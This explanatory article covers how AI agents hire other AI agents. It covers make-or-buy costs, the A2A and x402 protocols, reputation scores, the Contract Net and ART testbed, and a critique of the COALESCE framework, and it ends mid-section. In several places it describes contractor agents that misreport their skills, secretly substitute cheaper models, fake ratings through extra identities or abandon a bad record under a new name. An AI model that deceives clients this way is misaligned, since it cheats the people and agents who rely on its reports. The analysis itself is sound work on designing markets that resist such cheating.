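# Task outsourcing between AI agents in markets: delegation, contractor selection and reputation

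## Why one AI agent hires another, and what it cannot see

In task outsourcing between AI agents, one agent (the client) pays another (the contractor) to do a piece of work. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that can plan a task, use software tools and act without a person approving every step. Each agent acts for a principal, which is a person or an organisation. Gong (2026) stresses in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the legal principal stays human or institutional even when software carries out the transaction.

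Agents have much the same reasons to outsource as firms do. The contractor may own something the client lacks. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) starts with hardware. The language model Llama-3-70B needs about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory just to load, so a client that wants such a model for one job in fifty has little reason to keep the machine. The contractor may also be in the right place. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical robot that pays a second robot to do a task near the second robot's location, while the second robot pays a third agent to help judge whether the price is fair.

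### One job from start to finish

Suppose a company's bookkeeping agent has 200 scanned invoices to turn into a table. The company is the principal and its agent is the client. The client describes the task: which figures it wants, in what format, by when, and what counts as an error. It looks for candidates in a registry or among agents it has used before, and picks a contractor based on price, advertised skills and past record. The contractor does the work, perhaps hiring another contractor for the handwritten pages. The client then checks the result, for example by reading twenty of the invoices itself. It pays if it is satisfied, and records how the job went so that it or other clients can use the information next time.

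Shared standards now cover a good part of this. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025, lets clients find contractors and hand tasks over to them. A contractor that supports A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that gives its name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The client reads the card and sends a task, and the contractor reports back as the task moves from "submitted" to "working" to "completed" or "failed". The first stable version came out in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Most of the live uses that the foundation lists look like hand-offs between established partners, such as Huawei's phone assistant passing a job to an app, rather than clients choosing among contractors they don't know.

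Payment has its own standard, x402, which Coinbase released in May 2025 and named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". API Evangelist's *x402* describes how it works. The seller's server answers a request with a list of the payments it accepts, the client sends back a signed payment, and a third party, the facilitator, verifies and settles it, usually in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency). The client doesn't need to sign up for an account. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new x402 Foundation, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard and Google, had begun looking after the protocol.

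None of this helps the client decide whom to trust. The contractor writes its own card. A signature on the card shows who issued it, not whether the skills are real, and the card fields listed by Google Cloud don't include one for past results. The "completed" status is also the contractor's own report. An x402 client signs the payment when it makes the request, before it has seen any work.

### The make-or-buy rule

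Before choosing a contractor, the client has to decide whether to hire one at all, which economists call the make-or-buy decision. The theory goes back to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets can coordinate everything through prices. As *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) summarises it, his answer was that firms arise where organising a transaction internally costs less than conducting it through the market. Oliver Williamson later identified what makes the market costly to use, including the difficulty of specifying and monitoring what the other side has agreed to do.

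For one agent and one task the comparison comes down to a single line. The client should outsource if

price + checking cost + (failure rate × loss from a failure) < cost of doing the task itself.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the bookkeeping agent would spend $4 of computing time on the invoices and would make no mistakes. A contractor charges $2, and checking its work costs $0.50. Even with the check, a bad batch costs the company $10 in delay and repairs. The expected cost of outsourcing is then $2.50 plus $10 times the failure rate. Although the contractor charges half of what the agent would spend, hiring it saves money only if it fails less than 15% of the time.

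The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If checking costs $1.50 instead of $0.50, the contractor may fail at most 5% of the time. Tasks differ greatly in how easily a client can check them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts computer code, which a client can run against tests, with open-ended research, which needs either a trusted contractor or expensive oversight. The size of the loss matters as much. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) does a similar calculation for a human worker who hands a task to an AI system, but sets the penalty for a caught error at only the cost of redoing the task. With a penalty of $4 instead of $10, the bookkeeping agent could accept a failure rate of up to 37.5%. A client that makes mistakes of its own should also accept a higher failure rate. If it would botch one batch in twenty, at $10 each, its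 limit for the contractor rises from 15% to 20%.

Small tasks are not worth outsourcing. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "delegation overhead" for what the client spends on negotiating, drawing up the contract, checking the work, and deciding whom to hire. If the client could have processed the invoices itself for $0.40, the $0.50 check alone would have made outsourcing more expensive.

### Hidden quality and hidden effort

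The rule is easy to apply once the client knows the failure rate. It usually doesn't, for two different reasons.

One problem is hidden quality, meaning that the client cannot tell how good a contractor is before hiring it. Economists call this adverse selection. The standard account is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, and *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies it to the skills that agents advertise. In the invoice example, suppose half the contractors fail 5% of the time, half fail 45% of the time, and their cards look alike. A client that picks at random faces a 25% failure rate, so the most it can sensibly pay is $1, though it could pay up to $3 for a contractor it knew to be good. A good contractor that spends $1.50 doing the job properly would lose money at $1, so it leaves. Only the bad contractors remain, and with a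 45% failure rate they are not worth hiring at any price. The client and the good contractors therefore miss out on a deal at $2 that would have benefited both.

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that an agent with a verified identity may still exaggerate its abilities or fabricate its history.

The other reason is hidden effort, which economists call moral hazard. The client cannot see how the contractor does the work, and a capable contractor may run a cheaper model than the one it advertised or skip its own checks. The A2A protocol treats the contractor as opaque by design, as Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), so the client cannot see its model, tools or plan.

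Checking helps if the client does it often enough. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) notes that a client may check only some of the time to save money, and that a contractor which expects few checks may then deviate from the agreement. For example, if a contractor can save $0.80 by using a cheaper model, and every check would expose the switch and cost it the $2 payment, cheating pays whenever the client checks fewer than 40% of jobs. This assumes that the client can still withhold the $2, which it cannot do if it has already paid.

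### Turning a record into a score

What a client can often see is how earlier jobs turned out. A reputation score condenses those results, or other clients' ratings, into one number that serves as a forecast of the next job. The simplest with a real statistical basis comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who had online shopping in mind:

score = (good results + 1) / (good results + bad results + 2).

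The added 1 and 2 represent what the client assumes before it has any evidence. If the client starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then updates on the results, its beliefs follow a beta distribution, and the score is the average of that distribution. A contractor with no record gets 1/2, and one with seven good results and one bad gets 8/10.

A contractor with eight good results and two bad scores 9/12, or 0.75. Its expected failure rate is 25%, so outsourcing would cost $5 on average, and the bookkeeping agent should keep the task. A contractor with eighteen good results and none bad scores 19/20, or 0.95. Outsourcing to it would cost $3 on average, so the agent should hire it. Tomašev and colleagues would call the score reputation, a public history, and the agent's cut-off of 0.85 its threshold of trust, which is private and depends on the job, so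 the same contractor can be good enough for one task and not for another.

A contractor with no record has an expected failure rate of 50%, so even if it worked for free, the client's expected cost would be $5.50. It needs five good results in a row to raise its expected success rate above 0.85, but a client that strictly follows the rule will never give it a first job.

A reputation score is also less reliable the more the next job differs from past ones. Tomašev and colleagues observe that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Jøsang and Ismail's system can partly address these problems by giving more weight to feedback from valuable transactions and less to older feedback, in case the contractor has changed.

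### False ratings and fresh names

The formula counts fake ratings the same as real ones. If the contractor with eight good results and two bad also receives nine fake good ratings, its score becomes 18/21, about 0.857, which is just above the break-even point. The client now expects outsourcing to cost $3.93 and hires the contractor, believing that this saves seven cents. If the estimate of 0.75, made without the fake ratings, was right, the true expected cost is still $5.

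People faked good reputations long before there were AI agents. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by praising each other and by making some honest sales first. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party creates many identities that appear unrelated, for instance to rate itself. One defence in the Beta system is to weight each rating by the reputation of whoever gave it, so that praise from an identity with no record counts for nothing. Praise from identities that had first done a little honest business would still count.

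A contractor can also escape a bad record by starting again under a new identity, which is called whitewashing. In the invoice example, the contractor with eight good results and two bad needs nine more good ones in a row to pass 0.85, but under a new name it needs only five, if someone will hire a newcomer. Jøsang and Ismail knew of this problem and set it aside by assuming that no agent can change its identity.

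That assumption is less reliable for software agents than for sellers on a website, where the operator can demand a verified bank card and ban cheats. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models what happens when a new name is easy to get, using open registries such as ERC-8004 (a blockchain standard for agents' identities and ratings) as its main example. At any point, a contractor can work honestly and keep receiving the business its record attracts, or take what it can from its current jobs and restart from a worse position. It stays honest only if the future income it would lose, plus the cost of starting over, outweighs what it can take now. A better record brings in more business, which raises both what the contractor would lose by cheating and what it could take. The model is theoretical and is not based on measurements of live agents, but it shows why a high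 score does not by itself make a contractor safe to hire for a large job.

With escrow, a third party or a program holds the payment until the client, or someone both sides have agreed on, accepts the work. Gatta and colleagues describe how this works in ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026: the client deposits the money, the contractor submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the contractor gets paid or the client gets a refund. Escrow thus restores the threat of nonpayment, which the client needs to deter the contractor from putting in less effort when the client can't observe it.

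Refunding the fee for failed work has a limited effect on the make-or-buy calculation. If the bookkeeping agent recovers its $2 after every failure, the highest failure rate it can accept rises only from 15% to 18.75%, because the fee is just $2 of the $10 it loses each time. The evaluator also has to recognise bad work, and if the client could not do that cheaply, there is no obvious reason why the evaluator could.

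## Two systems from before language models: the Contract Net and the ART testbed

Researchers built programs that hire other programs long before language models existed. Two of these systems addressed different parts of the client's problem. The Contract Net, from 1980, is a procedure for matching tasks with contractors, and it assumes that contractors are honest. The Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, which hosted international competitions from 2006 to 2008, fixed the procedure and the prices and left each client to decide which agents to believe.

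### Announcement, bid, award, report

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a protocol for a network of computers that each hold some of the programs and data needed to solve a problem. A computer with a task has to find an idle computer suited to the task, with no central dispatcher to match them.

The main example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its computers have plenty of processing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but little processing power. A processing computer therefore acts as the client and broadcasts an announcement. The announcement briefly describes the task, lists the conditions for bidding (the bidder must have a sensor and be in area A), states what a bid must contain (the bidder's position and the name and type of each sensor), and sets a deadline.

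Each sensor computer that meets the conditions ranks the announcements it has received by distance to the client, nearest first, because communication is easier over a short distance. It sends the nearest client a bid just before the deadline. In the example, the bid from computer 42 lists three sensors. The client chooses on a different basis, picking a set of contractors that covers its area with a good mix of sensors, and awards computer 42 a contract to use two of its three. The contractor then sends back its results in a final report, or in several interim reports if the client requires them piece by piece.

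No money changes hands. The client chooses on suitability, and the contractor has also chosen the client.

A contractor can split its task and announce the parts to the rest of the network. It is then the client for those parts (Smith's term is "manager") and remains the contractor for the whole task. Each role applies only to a particular contract, and one computer often has both roles at once. If the original client cancels, the contractor must stop work and cancel its subcontracts too.

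Smith also planned for announcements that attract no bids. The client can ask every computer to say immediately whether it is busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks. Depending on the answers, the client waits, loosens the conditions, or does the task itself when it has time. Doing the task itself is a last resort and involves no comparison of costs like the make-or-buy rule. A client that already knows the right contractor can skip the bidding and send it a "directed" contract, which the contractor may refuse. Most live uses of A2A are hand-offs between established partners, much like these directed contracts.

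In 2002 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body for agent software, issued a standard version of the Contract Net protocol. In this version, a candidate that declines the job sends a refusal, the client notifies the losing bidders, and the contractor reports failure as well as success. Smith's original version left out notices to losing bidders to reduce message traffic. The COALESCE framework of 2025 still uses the protocol's basic sequence.

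The protocol assumes that bids are true and that a contractor which meets the conditions can do the work. Both assumptions are reasonable when one team designs the whole network. Smith's design lets a client detect that its contractor has failed and announce the task again, but it doesn't deal with a contractor that finishes on time and returns a wrong answer.

### Bidding by marginal cost

Smith left it to the user to decide which bid is best. Sandholm (1993) filled that gap for companies with competing interests, using delivery firms as the test case. Each firm's dispatch centre has an agent that plans its own truck routes and then tries to trade deliveries with the others. The agents bid their marginal cost, which is the difference that one more delivery makes to the total. In the notation of Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, the marginal cost of adding a task is

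cost(current tasks + new task) − cost(current tasks).

Suppose, with invented figures, that firm A's routes cost $500 a day and would cost $380 without one remote delivery. A announces that delivery with a maximum price of $120, the amount it would save. Firm B already has a truck passing nearby, and the extra stop would raise the cost of its routes from $400 to $440, so it bids $40. In Sandholm's tests the price was halfway between the maximum and the bid, which here is $80. A pays B $80, and each firm gains $40 without showing the other its route plan.

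The cost of one delivery can depend on the others, so trading deliveries one at a time can miss good deals. If A had two deliveries in the same village, dropping one might save only $10, because the truck would still have to go there for the other. Dropping both might save $120. B could offer to take one for $40 or both for $45, and A would accept only the offer for both. Sandholm's agents therefore bundled some deliveries before announcing them.

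The test used a week of real vehicle and delivery data from five dispatch centres in Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. According to Sandholm, trading cut transport costs considerably. At first, some agents could not process announcements as fast as they arrived, so Sandholm had the agents ignore the older ones.

Sandholm described the method as suitable for competitors as well as partners, and no agent has to accept a deal that looks bad for it. But the agents in the test bid their own estimates of cost, which a self-interested firm might not do. In the example, B can see A's maximum of $120. If B is the only bidder, it can bid $119 and keep nearly all of the gain. Rival bidders would limit this, since the client picks the cheapest bid. Sandholm noted that paying the winner exactly what it bid would be closer to real competition, but a bidder would still gain by asking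 for more than its cost. The client also compares bids on price alone, assuming that every contractor will deliver the goods equally well.

### Paying to withdraw

Bids were binding in both systems, which causes trouble when circumstances change between the bid and the work. An agent may have several bids open at once, and the cost of one job depends on which of the others it wins. Sandholm's agents priced each bid as if none of their other open bids would succeed, so they sometimes had to accept work at a loss. When Sandholm allowed each agent only one open announcement and one open bid at a time, every agent's costs fell steadily, but reaching the same savings took more rounds of negotiation.

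Suppose that firm B, after winning the delivery, loses its other customers in that area. The trip would now cost it $150, and the contract pays $80, so B would lose $70. Firm A could still make the delivery itself for $120, so it would be cheaper overall for B to drop out, but B has no right to. Under Smith's protocol, a contractor was bound once its bid had won, although the client could terminate the contract at any time without paying anything.

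*Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed letting either side withdraw by paying the other a penalty fixed in the contract. If the penalty is $50, both firms do better than if B had carried out the contract. B loses $50 instead of $70. A receives the $50 and spends $120 on the delivery, for a net cost of $70 instead of the $80 it had agreed to pay.

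If the penalty were $80, B would go ahead with the delivery, and the saving would disappear. If it were $20, A would be worse off than under the contract. At that penalty B would also withdraw if the trip cost it $110, even though it would still be the cheaper of the two. In experiments by An and Lesser in 2011, agents that negotiated the penalty along with the price did better as a group than agents whose penalty was set from outside.

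If A and B both want to withdraw, each has a reason to wait, because the first to withdraw pays the other the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser (2002) showed in *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* that such contracts still raise the expected payoff of all parties, and make some deals possible that neither side would sign if it could never withdraw. The contracts handle bad luck well, but they don't help a client that fails to notice poor work.

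### Appraisers that buy each other's opinions

By the mid-2000s researchers had produced many methods for judging which agents to trust, but tested them in so many different ways that nobody could compare them. The ART testbed was meant to provide a common test. *The ART of IAM*, by Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, describes the rules of the 2006 ART competition and how their entry, IAM, won it.

The players are programs that appraise paintings. In each round, simulated customers bring every appraiser some paintings and pay $100 for each valuation, however bad. An appraiser whose valuations are more accurate than its rivals' gets more customers in the next round. The program with the most money at the end wins, and the programs aren't told in advance how many rounds there will be.

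The paintings come from ten eras, and each appraiser is better at some eras than others. It can also spend more or less on studying a painting. Its typical error, as a fraction of the painting's true value, is

s + 0.5 / C,

where s is a number from 0.1 (expert) to 1 (ignorant) that the game fixes for each era, and C is the amount spent in dollars. An appraiser with s = 0.3 has a typical error of 80% if it spends $1 and 42.5% if it spends $4. However much it spends, it cannot get below 30%.

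When the appraiser gets a painting from an era it knows badly, it can become a client and buy a rival's opinion for $10. It then faces both hidden quality and hidden effort, because it can't see the rival's s or C. The rival may also invent a number, or take the money and send nothing, and has a motive to do so because the two compete for the same customers. The appraiser can also pay any other player $1 for a reputation report on a third player, given as a number between 0 and 1.

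The testbed combines the appraiser's own valuation with the opinions it buys, using weights that the appraiser chooses. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the typical errors, if the errors are independent. For example, if the appraiser's own error is typically 60% and the rival's is 30%, the appraiser should give its own valuation a weight of 0.2 and the rival's 0.8. The combined valuation then has a typical error of about 27%, which is better than either alone. Since the appraiser earns $100 for each painting and can win more customers by being accurate, this improvement can easily be worth the opinion's $10 price.

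### Direct experience compared with reported reputation

To choose those weights, a client has to know how accurate its contractors are, which IAM estimated from its own dealings with them. For each contractor and era, it kept a table of 100 possibilities, combining ten levels of expertise with ten levels of spending, all treated as equally likely at first. The game revealed each painting's true value after the round, and IAM used the contractor's error to adjust the probabilities, with some allowance for contractors that change their spending. An expert who spends $1 and a middling appraiser (s = 0.5) who spends $5 both have a typical error of 60%. The client cannot easily tell them apart, but it doesn't need to when weighting their appraisals of the next painting, because their typical errors are the same. The table served the same purpose as a Beta score, but it used the size of each error,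 while the Beta formula only counts good and bad results.

IAM also tested whether a contractor was lying by comparing its recent errors with those an honest appraiser would make with the worst expertise and a $1 budget. If the errors were too large even for such an appraiser, IAM ignored the contractor's opinions but kept buying some to make sure. Once it was more confident that the contractor was lying, IAM stopped dealing with it. When IAM sold opinions, it spent the same $4 on them as on its own valuations, but only one cent on opinions for known cheats.

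It never bought a reputation report. Teacy and colleagues give two reasons. Each game had only five players, so a client could deal with all of them in every round and soon knew them at first hand. The rules also didn't define what the number in a report meant. One player might base its reports on the typical error and another on the square of that error, so a buyer would first have to learn which measure each player used.

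IAM made an average profit of $131,583 a game in the final, 28% more than the runner-up, Neil. About 59% of its costs went on other players' opinions, and it chose its sources selectively. Of the 11,489 opinions it received from the other finalists, 92% came from Sabatini, an accurate player. The few from Frost and Joey had enormous errors. Like IAM, the other finalists made little use of reputation reports. Neil spent about 1% of its costs on them, and the remaining three spent nothing. Joey also bought no opinions but still reached the final, which Teacy and colleagues take as a sign that ignoring other agents may be better than using their information badly.

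This is decent evidence that reports add little when first-hand experience is easy to get. It is much weaker evidence about markets where experience is hard to get, and Teacy and colleagues expected reports to be most valuable there, as long as everyone agrees on what the numbers mean. The later competitions don't settle the matter. Games in 2007 had more players, and the Southampton team won again, by 50%. According to the University of Southampton, Teacy attributed this to the larger field, which gave the agent more chances to find reliable partners. The winner in 2008, Uno2008, came from a team that included Murillo and Muñoz. Its trust model could use reputation reports alongside its own experience and the certainty that appraisers stated about their opinions. It also had to decide when to stay with appraisers it knew and when to try new ones, a choice that hardly comes up with four possible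 contractors.

### Criticisms of the testbed

In the 2006 final, all five finalists sent out more opinions than they were paid for, and Teacy and colleagues could not tell whether the testbed or the programs caused the discrepancy. They recalculated the final as if every opinion had been paid for. IAM still came first, but its lead over Neil shrank from 28% to 4%, and Sabatini and Frost dropped to the last two places. They did not claim that the new scores were correct, since some of the opinions may not have been requested. Still, IAM's 28% lead depended so heavily on unpaid opinions that it is weak evidence for one way of choosing contractors over another.

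A second criticism is that a program's success may have depended on which opponents it faced. Carbo and Molina (2015), in *Evolutionary-inspired approach to compare trust models in agent simulations*, replayed all three competitions, but after each game they replaced the program that had earned least with another copy of the one that had earned most. A method that is good in general should spread and stay in the lead, but none of the three winners did so.

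| Competition | Official winner | Most common program at the end of the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | IAM | Joey (5 of 5 places) |
| 2007 | IAM2 | Artgente (10 or 11 of 16) |
| 2008 | Uno2008 | Connected (7 or 8 of 11) |

The 2006 replay is the most striking, because Joey, the program that had bought no opinions, took over completely. (Teacy and colleagues list Joey last of the five finalists, while Carbo and Molina list it second, so the official ranking is in some doubt.) The first program eliminated was Sabatini, which had supplied nearly all of IAM's outside opinions. Losing it probably hurt IAM, which was good at finding honest contractors but still needed some to be available, though Carbo and Molina don't test this explanation.

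The 2007 competition also included dummy players that the entrants could easily cheat. Carbo and Molina found that earnings were much lower without them. They also note that both the competition and their own replays included few trust methods and gave every player the same goal, which is unlikely in a real market. They could not run one year's programs in another year's testbed, so it is unclear how much of the difference between years comes from the programs and how much from changes to the game.

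### Where the assumptions fail for language-model agents

Smith's bidding conditions work because they concern simple facts, such as whether a computer has a sensor. A condition like "can read handwritten invoices" excludes hardly any language-model agents, since they can attempt almost any task described in words. Even an agent whose owner wants it to bid honestly may not know how often it fails. The remedy for breakdowns also covers a smaller share of failures, because a crashed contractor is easy to notice, but a table of invoices with plausible wrong figures looks like a finished job.

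Marginal-cost bidding has a similar weakness. Sandholm's agents could estimate the cost of a delivery from a route plan, but a language-model agent often cannot tell beforehand how many attempts a task will take. A binding bid is therefore partly a guess, and the agent is most tempted to cut corners when it has bid too low. A withdrawal penalty would let it leave the contract instead of doing poor work, if the client could be sure of collecting the money from an agent that can abandon its identity.

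One of Smith's difficulties was that the designers of a Contract Net had to agree on a precise vocabulary for each kind of task. This is less of a problem for language-model agents because they can read a description in ordinary English, but the client and contractor may understand that description differently.

The biggest change since the ART testbed is that nobody reveals the true value afterwards. IAM could learn about its contractors for the price of an opinion, because the true value was revealed after every answer in the game. The bookkeeping agent from the earlier example sees only the errors in the twenty invoices it checks, and open-ended work may have no agreed right answer.

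In ART, each appraiser's errors are independent of the others', so combining two opinions with typical errors of 30% reduces the error to 21%. But two contractors that run the same underlying model may well make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the combined error is 28%, so the client gains little by paying for the second opinion. An appraiser's expertise in an era also stayed fixed for the whole game in 2006, whereas the owner of a language-model agent can replace the model at any time without changing the agent's name or record.

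Finally, ART had few players, and their identities were fixed. In an open market with thousands of contractors, a client will have dealt with hardly any of them before. By Teacy and colleagues' reasoning, reputation reports should be worth buying in such a market, but a contractor there can also create the identities that write reports about it.

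## COALESCE: a cost formula for doing a task or outsourcing it

A Contract Net client chooses among bids without comparing them with its own cost of doing the task. COALESCE (Cost-Optimized and Secure Agent Labour Exchange via Skill-based Competence Estimation), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in June 2025, combines both decisions in one procedure for language-model agents. The client filters contractors by skill, estimates the total cost of hiring each one, ranks them, and either hires the best one or does the task itself. Bhatt and colleagues report savings of 41.8% in simulation and 20.3% with real language models. Their list of costs usefully extends the make-or-buy rule, but the 20.3% cannot be right given the prices they report.

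### Filtering by skill

The client first splits its task into subtasks and picks out those that would be expensive to do or that need skills it lacks. For each of these, it gives every candidate a match score:

match = 0.3 × listed skills + 0.5 × described skills + 0.2 × past performance.

"Listed skills" is the number of skills in both the task's requirements and the contractor's Agent Card, divided by the number in either. "Described skills" compares an embedding of the task with an embedding of the contractor's abilities. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents meaning. A candidate needs a match of at least 0.7.

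Suppose the invoice job needs three skills, and a contractor lists those three and one other. It scores 0.75 for listed skills, 0.8 for described skills and 0.9 for past performance, which gives a match of 0.805, and it passes. A contractor with the same other scores that lists twelve skills, including the three needed, gets only 0.25 for listed skills. Its match falls to 0.655, so the filter excludes it because of its extra skills. A newcomer identical to the first contractor except for having no history would also fail, with a match of 0.625, if having no history counts as zero.

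The contractor supplies its own list and description of skills, which together make up 80% of the match. It can pass by copying the task's requirements into its profile, without having done any jobs. Bhatt and colleagues propose benchmark tests and cryptographic certificates to back up such claims. They assume in their simulation that contractors report their abilities honestly, so the results don't show whether these safeguards would work.

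### What each option costs

The client's internal cost is the sum of computing time, memory, electricity, wear on the hardware, and opportunity cost, which is the value of the other work it has to put off:

opportunity cost = hourly value of the best waiting job × hours the task would take.

If the best job waiting for the bookkeeping agent is worth $6 an hour and the invoices would take twenty minutes, the opportunity cost of doing them is $2. If no job is waiting, it is zero. The agent may therefore do better to outsource the invoices on a busy day and do them itself on a quiet one, even if the contractor's price stays the same.

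The external cost of hiring a contractor is

price + data transfer + checking + integration + risk + penalty for delay.

Integration means fitting the contractor's result into the client's own work, for instance by converting its date formats. The price rises when demand exceeds the contractors' spare capacity. For the risk, Bhatt and colleagues use the formula

V × [1 − (1 − P_failure)(1 − P_security)(1 − P_quality)],

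where V is the value of the task and the three probabilities are those of outright failure, a security breach and poor quality. The product in the formula is the chance that none of these happens, assuming that they are independent. For a $10 task with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.10, it is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.846. The chance that something goes wrong is about 0.154, and the risk costs $1.54. Adding up the three probabilities would give $1.60, because it counts a job that goes wrong in two ways twice.

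The formula counts every mishap as a loss of only the task's value. A contractor that leaks 200 customers' invoices could do far more than $10 of damage. If a leak would cost the company $5,000, a 1% chance of one adds an expected cost of $50, and the client should do the job itself whatever the contractor charges. Bhatt and colleagues define an "impact severity multiplier" that could account for such losses, but they left it out of the formula.

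The internal cost has no risk term at all, which makes outsourcing look worse than it is for a client that makes mistakes too.

### A reliability score that fades

Bhatt and colleagues score reliability with the Beta formula, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with time:

reliability = Beta score × e^(−0.1 × months).

The idea is sensible, since a contractor's owner may have changed its model since the last job. But the formula pulls the score towards zero, which is the score of a contractor certain to fail. If the months count from the last job, a contractor with eighteen good results and no bad ones starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.47 after seven idle months, below the 0.5 that a newcomer gets. It could then raise its score by dropping its name and registering again, so the formula gives even honest contractors a reason for whitewashing.

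Jøsang and Ismail's way of giving less weight to old feedback avoids this problem. If the eighteen good results lose weight at the same rate, they count as about nine after seven months, and the score is still 0.91. Without new evidence, it gradually falls towards 0.5, a newcomer's score.

### Ranking by distance from an ideal

To rank the contractors that pass the skill filter, COALESCE uses TOPSIS (Technique for Order Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution), a general decision method from 1981. The client makes a table with a row for each contractor and columns for external cost, reliability, delay and security risk. It rescales the columns to make dollars and probabilities comparable, and multiplies each column by a weight that depends on current conditions and on past weights. Then it puts together an imaginary ideal candidate from the best value in each column, and an imaginary worst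 candidate from the worst values. Each contractor's score is

distance from the worst / (distance from the ideal + distance from the worst).

A contractor that is best in every column scores 1, and one that is worst in every column scores 0. The client hires the top contractor if its score is above 0.6 and the client's confidence in the decision is above 0.8. Otherwise it does the task itself.

This final test never compares the external cost with the internal cost. The procedure calculates both and feeds them into a game-theoretic step, but the decision doesn't use the result. A TOPSIS score only compares the contractors with each other, which can lead the client to outsource a job it should do itself or keep one it should outsource. Suppose, with invented figures, that three contractors are available for the invoice job, cost and reliability have equal weight, and the bookkeeping agent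 could do the job itself for $4.

| Contractor | External cost, including risk | Reliability | Score if only A and B apply | Score if all three apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.00 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| B | $3.30 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| C | $9.00 | 0.40 | – | 0 |

If only A and B apply, neither reaches a score of 0.6, so the agent does the job itself and spends at least 70 cents more than it needs to. If C also applies, A and B both score highly by comparison with C, so the agent outsources, even though nothing about A or B has changed. If all three charged a hundred times as much, their scores would hardly fall, and the agent would still hire one of them.

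The agent also prefers B to A, although A is 30 cents cheaper after allowing for its failures. Reliability counts twice, once within the external cost and once in its own column. Bhatt and colleagues lower the weights of correlated columns, which may reduce the double counting but doesn't remove it. A simpler rule would be to hire the contractor with the lowest external cost if that is below the internal cost.

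The confidence requirement adds little protection, because confidence measures how consistent the results of past decisions have been. A client whose decisions had all failed would have a confidence of 1.

Banerjee (2026) points out in *Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits* that TOPSIS needs no training data, so a client can use it from the first day. But it tends to send too much work to the top performers. In Banerjee's simulations, TOPSIS and a rule that always picks the contractor with the highest reputation overloaded contractors 23 to 29 times in 200 rounds.

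### One task in ten at random

With a probability of 10%, the client hires a contractor at random instead of ranking them, and the random choice can include those that failed the skill filter. Computer scientists call this epsilon-greedy exploration, where epsilon is the share of random choices. A client that always hires the contractor with the best record never finds out whether an untried one is better.

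The random draw may be the only way for a contractor without a record to get work. With thirty candidates, each can expect one random job in every 300 tasks. A newcomer needs five good results in a row to satisfy the bookkeeping agent, which would take about 1,500 tasks unless the newcomer can also use results from other clients.

The client pays for these trials. A newcomer that charges $2 and is expected to fail half the time costs the bookkeeping agent $7.50 on average, which is $3.50 more than doing the job itself. Spread over ten tasks, the extra cost is 35 cents a task. A contractor with a reliability of 0.95 saves the agent $1 a job, so one trial uses up the savings from three or four such jobs.

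Random choice is also wasteful, because a contractor that has failed ten times in a row has the same chance of being picked as a newcomer. Bhatt and colleagues suggest replacing it with methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the client draws a plausible success rate for each contractor from its beta distribution and treats the draw as the true rate. A newcomer's draw would exceed the bookkeeping agent's cut-off of 0.85 about 15% of the time, while a contractor with two good results and eight bad ones would practically never exceed it.

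### The reported savings

Bhatt and colleagues tested COALESCE in a simulation and in two runs with real models.

| | Simulation | Real models, no random choices | Real models, 10% random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 239 runs | 35 tasks | 240 tasks |
| Reported saving | 41.8% | 1.9% | 20.3% |
| Share of tasks outsourced | 33.0% | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| Share of random choices | 10.0% | 0% | 11.4% |

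The simulation had between 5 and 50 clients, with two contractors for each client, and covered periods of 1 to 30 days. It involved no language models. Bhatt and colleagues drew the contractors' abilities, prices and workloads from probability distributions based on hardware specifications and cloud prices, and assumed that contractors were perfectly reliable. The 41.8% is therefore an estimate of how much clients could save by using cheaper or better-suited hardware if hidden quality and hidden effort did not exist. The simulation didn't test the risk term or the reliability score.

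Savings were largest in the smallest market, at 70.9% with five clients and ten contractors, and fell to 35.4% with 50 clients and 100 contractors. Without the two smallest markets, the average saving is about 38%. Clients in the smallest market outsourced only about a third of their tasks, so those tasks must have made up at least 70.9% of the original costs, even if the contractors had worked for free. This is possible if a few tasks were very expensive.

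The write-up is inconsistent. For the one-day simulation, Bhatt and colleagues report a saving of 0% in the text and 27.1% in the table; for the three-day simulation, they report 55.4% and 35.2%. They describe seventeen configurations but list results for thirteen, leaving out the four longest periods, including a twenty-day simulation with a claimed saving of 98%. The listed savings average 41.9%, which matches the headline figure. The figures in the text probably come from a different set of runs.

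### Why the 20.3% cannot be right

In the test with real models, clients could hire GPT-4 for $2.00 a task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $1.50, or a budget service for $0.80. The financial tasks included analysing documents and assessing risks. Bhatt and colleagues put the cost of doing a task locally at $0.00002.

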